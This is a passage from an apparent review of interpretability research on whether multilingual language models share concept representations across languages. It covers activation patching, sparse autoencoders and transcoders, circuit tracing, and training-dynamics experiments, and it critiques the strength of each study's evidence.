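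Dumas and colleagues copied states at the last token of the word to be translated, overwriting the chosen layer and all later ones. They first copied from a single German-to-Italian prompt. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began no later than layer 15. After that layer, information about the word has already reached the end of the prompt. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that concepts transfer only when the copying starts early.

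They then replaced the single state with an average over five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The probability of the correct Chinese word didn't fall. It rose above the level for the single prompt, and the same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. (The stage with the old concept in the new language was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, so these models may work out language and concept at more nearly the same time.)

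The averaged states also worked outside translation. Dumas and colleagues gave models a list of words with their definitions, and overwrote the state of the last word with an averaged state for a different concept. The models then defined the new concept, and their definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones they wrote when they saw the word itself, or closer. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the representation does not seem specific to translation.

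### How much the average proves

The improvement from averaging depends on mixing languages, not just on removing noise. Dumas and colleagues found no gain when they averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words. They argue that the improvement only makes sense if the model represents concept and language separately, and compare the average to a majority vote in which each language contributes evidence about the concept.

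However, entangled states could produce a gain too. Suppose "Buch" has the state (4, 0), the Spanish "libro" has (0, 4), and the model has a separate route from each word to the Chinese word. The first route adds the first number to the Chinese word's score, and the second route adds the second number. Either state alone gives a score of 4. The average, (2, 2), also gives 4, but if normalization restores the vector to its original length, it becomes (2.8, 2.8) and the score rises to about 5.7. The average would fail only if the two signals interfered with each other, so the gain rules out only entanglement with interference. The better argument against the remaining kinds is that they require so many routes, including routes between languages that rarely appear together in the training data.

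The main test also has a small flaw. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the model could have copied part of the answer from the average. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 256 pairs of words from 398 nouns, and counted only whole words as correct, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. For most pairs of languages, the model translated the averaged state at least about as accurately as the word itself, so copying is an unlikely explanation for the result.

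Körner and colleagues also examined individual answers and found that some of the gain came from resolving ambiguous words or no longer copying the source word, rather than from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM ordinarily translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it gave the expected "attorney", because the other languages have different words for the two meanings. The model also tended to copy the French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the averaged state it gave "tower". A shared representation should produce an average that keeps the languages' common meaning. But the size of the gain depends partly on how many ambiguous words are in the test, so it is a poor measure of how well a model represents concepts. Averaging also made translation into English worse for the rarest French and Spanish words.

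The shared state may not be neutral between languages either. Körner and colleagues tried copying it from a prompt in which the model only had to repeat an English word. This worked best at first when the answer was in English. When the answer was in Russian or Chinese, the average over other languages did as well or better, but never did better than ordinary translation from English. These results would be consistent with a shared state close to the English one, and so with the claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that models pivot through English.

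### Easy words and an easy task

Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 words that are easy to picture, such as "book" and "lemon". Most languages have a close equivalent for each. They note that they did not test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The nouns in the EuroLLM experiments are more varied, including "poverty" and "culture", but they come from a dataset in which every word has a translation. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some kinds of expression, including honorifics, can't be mapped from one language to another without loss. If so, a test that scores translations would have no right answer for them.

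Translation also favours shared representations, because a model that can translate "Buch" into Chinese must connect the two words somewhere. Patching can locate this connection without showing that the model uses it for anything else. The test with definitions helps here, but a model can memorise a definition of "lemon". The imaginary model that had only a dictionary entry for "debt" might pass both tests. Its state for the French "dette" would produce "债务" in a Chinese prompt, and perhaps a textbook definition.

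### Facts, and a different order

Recalling a fact is somewhat harder, because the answer does not appear in the prompt in any language. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copied the state at the last token of an English prompt into prompts in other languages. They used facts the models already got right, and varied which parts of the two prompts matched.

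Suppose the English prompt is "France's capital is", and the Spanish one is about France's official language. When XGLM or a larger version of EuroLLM received a middle-layer state from the English prompt while processing the Spanish one, it often output "París", with the Spanish accent. The state had transferred the relation "capital of" but not English. If the Spanish prompt was about Germany's capital instead, a state from somewhat later layers often produced "Berlin" in its English spelling. This state also specified English, but the model still took the country from the Spanish prompt. When both prompts were in English, states from later layers transferred the answer itself, such as "Paris".

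These models therefore determine the relation first, then the language and finally the answer. Both teams describe this as the opposite of the order in translation, where the language came before the concept. But the concept of lemon in the translation task corresponds more closely to the answer here than to the relation. The relation specifies what to do with France, much as the examples in a translation prompt specify that the task is to translate. Since the answer comes after the language in both tasks, the two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

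They also agree that language and content can be changed separately, at least at some layers. In mT5, however, which has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time, and Fierro and colleagues could not tell whether they were entangled. Later layers also seem more tied to a particular language. In *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), a study of questions that combine several facts, feed-forward outputs copied from late layers in one language tended to suppress the correct answer in another.

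### Whole sentences

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied longer texts, using sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence that the model had also translated well.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 16 often switched the output to English, if that was the language of the successful prompt. States from the right and wrong sentences both raised the score for similarity to the English reference translation by 28.5 points, so copying at this layer transferred the language but no detectable content. Without the wrong-sentence control, this gain would have looked like evidence that the meaning had moved. Content did transfer at layer 17. When both prompts asked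 for the same output language, the state from the right sentence raised the score by 1.8 points, and the state from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4.

Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, again with one layer between English and content. The change was more gradual in Llama. The choice between close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian came much later, at layer 24 in Gemma, and copying a state rarely changed it. So a model may determine the broad choice of language before the content and the exact language after it.

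Qian and Scherrer cite a reading test as further evidence that copying a state carries content between languages. When the state came from a language in which the model had answered correctly, Gemma's accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. A state from a different question left accuracy near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the correct letter is the same in every language. The copied state may have contained only the letter, so this result is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than the translation result.

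Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used patching to find the attention heads that matter for translating sentences. Some heads mattered for choosing the language, and largely different ones for keeping the sentence's meaning. In Gemma 3 12B, adding the average outputs of about 1 per cent of heads of each kind was sufficient to make the model translate without any instruction, about as well as it did with one. Switching off the language heads made the model mix several languages when it translated out of English, which shows that it needs them.

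The outputs of the heads for meaning also worked when they came from a different pair of languages, with exceptions for languages the model knows poorly, such as Wolof. These outputs are averages over many sentences, so they do not contain the meaning of any particular one. They make the model preserve whatever meaning the prompt has. The outputs have a task in common across languages, and the model still has to get the content from the prompt.

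### Routes the model may not normally use

Patching puts a model into a state that ordinary text would not produce. In the main experiment, a vector formed while the model was reading about a book is placed among vectors for a lemon. An average over five languages is even more unusual, since no single text would produce it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses constructed examples to show how such a state can activate a hidden pathway, so that the network gives the answer the researchers expected but by a route it never otherwise uses.

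Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often successful patches rely on unusual activity. They kept a model's later neurons within their normal range for the answer in question and checked whether the patch's effect disappeared. If it did, the patch had probably relied on unusual activity. In four unmodified models, none of the successful patches that copied a complete state failed this check. The tasks were all in English, such as choosing between "is" and "are", so the finding is reassuring about the basic method but provides little evidence about averages across languages.

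The check also rarely detects unusual combinations of neuron activity when each neuron stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen tested it by planting hidden pathways in the models. It detected 80 to 94 per cent of the cases in which a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which only the combination was unusual. An averaged concept could plausibly produce such combinations.

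Even a patch that uses the normal route may not involve the model's most abstract parts. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated their search for influential heads by copying outputs between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, they still found heads tied to a question format rather than the most abstract ones.

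## Features and circuits that serve several languages

Patching a whole internal state moves everything in it, including the meaning, the language and the form of the expected answer. To learn what each part does, researchers have to separate the parts. Most neurons are polysemantic, so many researchers prefer to train a tool to find features rather than study individual neurons.

### How the tools find features

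The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a list of ingredients. The list is usually many times longer than the state vector, and each feature on it has a direction of its own. Given a state, the tool computes an activation for every feature, which is zero for nearly all of them. It then multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which in words is to minimise

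loss = ‖state − reconstruction‖² + λ × sum of activations

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

A tool could rebuild the state (3, 4) from two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and activations of 3 and 4, or from one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature. This preference for short descriptions is an assumption about how models store information. The tool would report one feature even if the model had two separate parts.

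A transcoder has nearly the same objective, but it rebuilds the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in three small models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a cross-layer version in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

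Once features have replaced the neurons, researchers can draw a circuit for a single prompt as a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens, through the active features, to the scores for the next token. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature at its start times the weight of the connection, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Extra nodes represent whatever the features failed to reconstruct. To make the sums work, Ameisen and colleagues keep each head's attention pattern fixed. They then remove weak nodes and arrows, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They group and label the remaining features by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers must check by changing the features in the model itself.

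### Plural, past and feminine

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared across languages for grammatical categories such as plural number, past tense and feminine gender. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90 per cent English, with Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

Researchers trained a probe for each grammatical category and language to recognise the category from the model's middle layer. They estimated how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder influenced the probe, and kept the 32 most influential. For some categories, two languages had up to about 21 of these features in common, an overlap of 50 per cent when the features on both lists are divided by the features on either. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.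 Llama, which is mostly English, shared about as many features between languages as Aya did.

Brinkmann and colleagues selected features in each language for their influence on Llama's probes. When they ablated every feature selected in at least two languages, the probes' performance fell to 61 per cent on average, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 67 per cent, so that quarter accounts for most of the loss. But a loss is unsurprising when the features were selected for their influence on the probes. The researchers also did not ablate a matching set of features that matter in only one language, and a probe may use information that the model does not use.

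Their translation experiment is better evidence, because it changes what the model writes. As Llama translated between English, German and French, the researchers raised one hand-picked feature well above its usual values. This often switched the targeted category in the translation and rarely disturbed the others, though for some categories one feature was often not enough. In another example, translated from Turkish, raising the past-tense feature changed "The TV news is showing" to "A television news program showed". The new translation also left out a chimney that was in the original, so the tense was not the only thing that changed. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had no similar effect on the model's writing.

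One feature for a grammatical category, the past tense, has the same function in several languages, which is functional abstraction across languages. The model can put a verb in the past tense without working out what follows from an event being over, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against cognitive abstraction.

### The opposite of small

In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues studied a word's meaning together with an operation on it. Their circuits for the three prompts about "small" have the same outline. Features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, while other features keep track of the language and select the right word. They tested the outline by changing one part at a time in the real model:

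- For the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- For the operand, they replaced the features for size on "small", "petit" and "小" with features for temperature from the English word "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- For the language, they replaced the early features that track it with those for another language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

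The synonym features came from English but worked in French and Chinese prompts, which is hard to explain if each language has its own circuit. They began to work at about the same strength in all three languages, roughly four times their activation in the English synonym prompt. However, the published results used six times that activation, and such unnatural strengths raise the same worry as patching, that the effect may depend on routes the model does not normally use.

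The experiment supports functional abstraction across languages, both for a word meaning (smallness) and for an operation (taking the opposite). It also comes a little closer to cognitive abstraction than the grammatical features do, because the model could combine the operation with a new operand. But "hot" and "cold" are a very familiar pair, so a test of whether the model can apply the idea of an opposite more widely should use operands whose opposites it has to work out.

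To measure how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for the pairs that included Chinese. Translations have names and numbers in common that could raise the overlap above the baseline, so the pairs with no common alphabet are stronger evidence. Still, the shared features for largeness often promote the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as Haiku's default output.

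The same work also describes a feature shared across subject areas. It helps Haiku add numbers ending in 6 and 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active on a table of astronomical observations and on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can get the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So an operation can have the same function in arithmetic and in a bibliography, and the evidence here includes an intervention as well as the feature's activity.

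### Sharing without English

A model trained mostly on English might share features across languages only because it processes them all through English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text, and one further model was trained without English. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

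Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages, using an entropy measure much like the one Tang's group used for neurons. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features can form without English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property". That seems too strong, since their 4-layer models did not show the rise and fall, and they varied the training data much more than the architecture.

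The score measures only activity, but the circuits give some idea of what the features do. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the circuits in all five languages ran through shared groups of features in the middle layers. For "It was a piece", where the next word is a preposition, the circuit stayed mostly specific to English. In these circuits, then, the languages mainly share the meanings of content words. This is compatible with the shared grammatical categories in Llama, because many languages have a plural, but the pairing of "piece" with "of" is specific to English.

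In the model trained on 90 per cent English, the circuit for the Arabic prompt about the opposite of "men" lacked a group of features for men and women, and the model got the answer wrong. Adding the group's directions to the residual stream produced the right answer. The later layers could evidently use the shared features in Arabic, which is evidence of a shared function, though the researchers had to search for a strength at which the intervention worked. In the models trained on 50 per cent English or less, the circuit already included the group. Changing the output language was harder than in Haiku. Swapping the late language features made the target word much more probable relative to others, but getting the right word usually took further changes.

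### Making the verb agree

Researchers can also look for shared circuits without training a tool to find features. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched single attention heads in six models from five families to find which heads make a verb agree with its subject, as in Spanish "yo meto" (I put) and "tú metes" (you put). Of the 29 languages they studied, 24 change the verb to match its subject in the tested cases, four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) do not, and English does so only for "he", "she" or "it".

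Each prompt gives a verb to conjugate in the present tense and ends just before the last token of the conjugated form. Suppose the ending "-es" leads "-o" by 4 points after "tú" and trails it by 4 after "yo". If copying one head's output from the "tú" run into the "yo" run reduces the deficit to 2, that head has recovered 2 of the 8 points, or 25 per cent. Gidi and colleagues computed this percentage for every head to map the important heads for each language. Within a model, the maps of two languages that conjugate verbs had an average correlation of 0.59. The figure ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which grammatical persons they compared.

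The maps for languages that conjugate verbs were much less similar to the maps for languages that don't than to one another. The comparison between the two groups used a different measure, the rise in the score of the correct ending. In all six models, English came closer to the conjugating languages when the subject was "he". Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share the circuit when languages need the same operation. Noise may also explain part of the contrast. If the verb is the same after every pronoun, heads have little to restore, and a map of such small effects will be noisy and correlate poorly with any other map. Noise of this kind doesn't explain the high correlations among conjugating languages.

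The shared heads also seemed to have similar roles, though this is weaker evidence than their locations. Gidi and colleagues summarised each head by the shares of its attention that went to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else, and found an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages. But with only three shares, most profiles look alike. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which they treat as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

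In this study the shared part is a grammatical operation, which is evidence for functional abstraction across the languages that require it. Gidi and colleagues point out that they used artificial prompts, kept only cases the models got right, and left out the feed-forward blocks.

### Has the tool found the features or made them?

Unlike the agreement study, the other three are open to the objection that the tool may impose its features on the model. An early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found that learned features were easier to interpret than several alternatives, but what such a result means is now much less clear.

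Korznikov and colleagues built artificial states, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known features, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the states. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

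They also trained interpretability tools on real language models while keeping part of each tool random. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The partly random tools did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

| Test | Normal tool | Partly random tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
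| Finding single features that track a property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A feature labelled "plural" may therefore not be a unit that the model uses, even if it passes the usual tests. This weakens the claim that the model represents different languages in similar ways, but by less. If a model has similar states for an English sentence and its French translation, any fixed set of directions, even a random one, will give similar activations for both. The overlap would still reflect a real similarity between the states, but the division into features could be arbitrary. Repeating the overlap measurements with partly random sets of directions would show how much the learned features add.

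In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to predict which tokens activate it. In the larger models, the labels often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. This is likely because the autoencoder can pick up structure that is already in the text. If "giraffe" always enters a network as the same vector, the autoencoder can find a feature for "giraffe" even if the network is untrained.

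Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still respond to one or a few. This is good but partial evidence that multilingual features come from training, because "small", "petit" and "小" are different tokens and a random network would not be expected to treat them alike. The evidence is weaker for closely related languages, which share many word fragments.

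### Split features and partial circuits

A tool that finds a real concept may still split it into the wrong features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the tool got larger. If one idea can split into several features by context, it can also split by language, so a count of shared features may well be too low. The count also depends on the size of the tool, so Haiku's 20 shared features out of 27 are a poor measure of how much the model shares across languages. Comparing Haiku with a smaller model is difficult for a similar reason, because each model needs its own tool. Researchers can reduce the problem by grouping related features by hand, but the results then depend on their judgement.

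Researchers guess the labels from examples, and some turn out to be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that covered all sums ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check 10,000 addition problems, but no one can list every context in which smallness matters. Interventions are the best available check on a label. Replacing "small" with "hot" would be very unlikely to produce the opposite of "hot" in three languages if the labels were badly wrong, although this result doesn't establish the exact limits of a feature's meaning.

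A circuit also covers only part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer test model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the prompts. In one representative graph, features supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence ran through features all the way from prompt to answer. The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first, although predictions get much worse for effects many layers later.

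The graphs don't show why attention heads attend where they do. In the "opposite of small" example, the model seems to get from opposites to largeness by changing where heads attend, so the graph misses that step. Lindsey and colleagues call this a weakness of their method. They also report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The cases can show that shared circuits exist in Haiku, but not how often the model relies on them.

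A more recent objection is that these tools can misrepresent the number of steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that they can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps with the same output. The penalty on activations can encourage this, because using fewer features lowers the loss. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Because the error removes steps, it probably did not create the chain from smallness to largeness in Haiku. But it could have hidden a step in between, such as one through an English word, which people who think models pivot through English would expect to find.

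Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so researchers outside Anthropic can now repeat this kind of experiment. It would be most useful to trace the same prompts with tools of different types and sizes, and keep only the shared steps that appear every time and still work when researchers intervene on them.

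## How shared representations form during training

Tests on a finished model can locate a shared representation, but they can't show why the model formed one. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) or train many small models on data that differ in a single respect. Both methods give more control than Chen and colleagues' comparison of model generations, where many things changed at once.

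### From separate neurons to shared ones

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed neurons through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected English sentences with and without the concept. They then machine-translated these sentences into the other languages.

For each language, they scored how well each neuron picks out the sentences that contain the concept. The score, called the neuron's expertise, is average precision, which Liu and colleagues also used for their relation neurons. The method comes from *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), which calls high-scoring neurons expert units. Suppose two of six sentences are about earthquakes, and we rank all six by a neuron's highest activation in each. At each earthquake sentence, we calculate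 the share of sentences up to that rank that are about earthquakes, and the neuron's expertise is the average of these shares. In Spanish, the earthquake sentences rank first and second, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/2 and the expertise is 1. In Chinese, they rank second and fifth, so the shares are 1/2 and 2/5 and the expertise is 0.45. The neuron is therefore an expert unit for earthquakes in Spanish but not in Chinese.

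Riemenschneider and Frank then correlated the scores of all neurons between each pair of languages, and counted how many of the top 500 experts in one language were also among the top 500 in the other. The correlations were weak at step 1,000 of training, much stronger by step 100,000, and almost unchanged at step 400,000. These correlations probably developed later than the bands for patterns in the OLMo-2 snapshots, which appeared within the first few per cent of training. By the end, two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 experts. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, since BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks.

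The sentences are translations of one another, so the names and numbers they share could make the scores agree. But the sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so the names and numbers can't explain the growth by themselves. The location of the shared neurons also suggests that they respond to more than spelling. The first layers had many experts but little overlap between languages, and most of the overlap was in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Languages in the Latin alphabet agreed more with one another than with other languages, but so did four Dravidian languages of southern India, each with its own script.

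*Copy First, Translate Later*, a 2026 study, describes a similar development in translation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on nine languages, first relied on copying words and only later developed more general ways of translating.

To test how expert neurons affect the model's output, Riemenschneider and Frank took the top 500 for a concept in Spanish and held each at its median activation on sentences containing that concept. They prompted the model with only the marker that starts a sequence, so the prompt did not determine the language or the subject. At training step 10,000, the earthquake experts led the model to write in Spanish about tremors and volcanoes. At step 400,000, the experts found in Spanish sentences led it to write in English, for example about strong earthquakes in Japan.

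One would expect this if the neurons had come to represent the concept without the language, but the evidence is uneven. Riemenschneider and Frank measured the language of 20,000 texts per checkpoint but give only examples of their subject matter. English was also the most common language in the training data, so the model would probably default to it. The language of the texts kept changing after step 100,000, with more French and Chinese at some checkpoints, although the overlap between neurons barely changed. Expert neurons found using Swahili sentences never produced much Swahili, so they did not show the shift from language-specific to shared neurons.

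Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the merging to compression. They argue that a model with limited capacity can't keep a separate entry for every concept in every language, so it learns to store each concept once and add the language when it generates text. They point out that as the overlap grew, a probe became less accurate at identifying the language from the earlier layers. They also found that scores in one language became more informative about scores in another as the correlations rose, but almost any cause of the overlap would produce this result. A direct test would compare models that differ only in capacity. The larger BLOOM model, with over twelve times as many parameters, showed the same trends.

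### Changing what a model reads

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (*Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, 2025) trained many tiny models from scratch, most with about 2 million parameters, and controlled all of their training text. The text gave the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. It used two artificial languages, each a set of sentence patterns made of random words, but names, cities and years were the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. After training, the researchers tested each model on the single-language facts in the other language.

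The models answered nearly all questions correctly in the language of the original fact, even when the sentence pattern was new. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. One model recalled all the years across languages but not all the cities, so recall across languages can fail for one kind of fact and not another.

Blum and colleagues traced the difference to what a model learns first. Suppose 80 per cent of the birthplaces in Spanish texts are Madrid and the rest Athens, and Greek texts have the opposite proportions. Before the model has learned anything about a person, it can predict the city correctly 80 per cent of the time from the language alone. The language is then informative, meaning that it helps predict the answer. It is also extractable if it is easy to recognise, as Greek is from its alphabet. When both conditions hold, a model learns early to separate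 the languages and stores each language's facts separately.

To measure the separation, they took the residual stream just before the answer and computed

unification = similarity of a fact's states between languages / similarity of its states within one language

The score is the similarity of states between languages divided by their similarity within one language, so similarities of 0.6 and 0.9 give a score of 0.67. Over many training runs, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy across languages. Models that transferred facts badly went through an early phase in which two sentences in the same language had more similar states than two sentences about the same fact. The score needs only training examples, and it was about as good as a small test set for choosing the runs that would transfer facts well.

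The researchers then changed the two factors on purpose.

| Change to the training data | Effect on the language cue | Recall across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Add new facts until each answer is equally common in both languages | Less informative | Better |
| Add the same new facts, but in the language where the answer is already more common | More informative | Worse |
| Feed in single characters, all in lower case | Harder to extract | Better |
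| Feed in single characters, with one language in capitals | Easier to extract | Worse |
| Use more sentence patterns in each language, with no words that reveal it | Harder to extract | Better |

The first change helped even when no fact appeared in both languages, so a model doesn't need translated facts to merge its representations. Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, did not have this effect. The results for single characters also show why it matters how a tokenizer splits text. When Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English in their small models' training data, they used tokenizers trained on equal amounts of all five languages so that tokenization wouldn't affect the comparison.

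When a finished model has similar states for French and Chinese and answers correctly in both, the reason may simply be that its training data contained the fact in both languages. Blum and colleagues knew which facts each model had been trained on in which language, so a correct answer in the other language had to come from transfer. They also changed one property of the data and found that the representations and the answers changed together, in the direction they had predicted. This is much stronger evidence of a link between representation and behaviour than a correlation across commercial models. It does not quite show that merged states cause the transfer, because the data could affect the two separately. Changing the states directly in a trained model, as in activation patching, would help settle that.

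The evidence from larger models is more mixed. Blum and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found that the models' answers in a language were more consistent with their English answers when that language shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But when the comparison started from Chinese or Japanese, the number of shared tokens explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Languages that share many tokens also tend to be related and to have similar subject matter, so this correlation alone is weak evidence about extractability.

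### Is a shortage of space the cause?

Blum and colleagues also trained models a tenth and ten times the usual size, and size had little effect on how readily the models merged their representations across languages. If compression were the main cause of merging, the smaller models should have merged more readily. All of these models were tiny by current standards, but so was the set of facts they had to learn. Merging depended on whether the data made it useful for the model to tell the languages apart.

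Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that were under no pressure to share representations, because each had learned a single language from different texts and they had no parameters in common. For every pair of languages, they used translated sentences to find the single rotation that best maps the first model's states onto the second's. On new sentences, after this rotation, the closest state in the second model belonged to the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without it.

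The rotation also preserved factual information. Zhou and colleagues rotated the English model's state for one country and substituted it for another country's state in the German model. This made the first country's capital more probable in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for states from the German model itself and about half for random vectors. These figures count any rise in probability, even if the capital did not become the model's answer. The states of different models also became more alike as the amount of training text grew.

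Much of the similarity between languages therefore seems to come from what people write about, and a model can learn it from one language alone. This leaves less of the similarity to be explained by compression. Two languages in a single model could still have the same arrangement of meanings but use entirely different neurons for it, as the English and German models do before the rotation. Aligning the two arrangements requires some further cause, which might be a shortage of space, but might also be the names, numbers and borrowed words that texts in many languages share.

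### Abstraction as agreement between differences

Dumas and colleagues described a word's state as the sum of a concept and a language. If that is right, subtracting the Spanish state from the English one should leave the same vector for every word. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses this kind of agreement to define abstraction. They compute the difference vector that a property makes in each of two contexts, then take the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

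For example, the vector difference between "king" and "queen" should resemble the difference between "man" and "woman". If the first difference is (0, 2) and the second is (1, 2), their cosine similarity is 4 / (2 × √5), or about 0.89, so gender has a similar direction in both pairs.

Yang and colleagues worked out how this number changes as a simple network learns about coloured shapes. Let s be the part of the network's state that depends only on shape, and let c be a part at right angles to it that depends on the combination of shape and colour. Replacing a circle with a square changes the state by 2(s + c) among red objects and by 2(s − c) among blue ones. The cosine of these two vectors is

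abstraction = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖c‖² / ‖s‖²

A network is therefore less abstract the more it represents particular combinations. One can calculate the same ratio for the inputs the network receives and for the outputs it has to learn. After long training, abstraction settles at

(1 − √(ν of inputs × ν of outputs)) / (1 + √(ν of inputs × ν of outputs))

With ratios of 0.4 and 0.1, the square root of their product is 0.2 and abstraction ends at 0.67. If either ratio is zero, it ends at 1. So the final value depends on the data, much as merging did in the artificial languages.

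During training, abstraction can rise above its final value and then fall. When the network's initial weights are smaller, abstraction gets closer to 1 and stays there longer. Abstraction also increases from layer to layer if the outputs are more abstract than the inputs. The theory's predictions about initial weights and depth held in small image networks, even though these networks break several of its assumptions.

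These results are for networks without activation functions, which shrink or cut off negative totals. For two common families of activation function, Yang and colleagues proved that if abstraction is already positive, the function can't increase it and generally reduces it. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers, where neurons are never scarce. Networks with such layers can still form abstract representations, which is another reason to doubt that compression is necessary.

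### An ablation that increases abstraction

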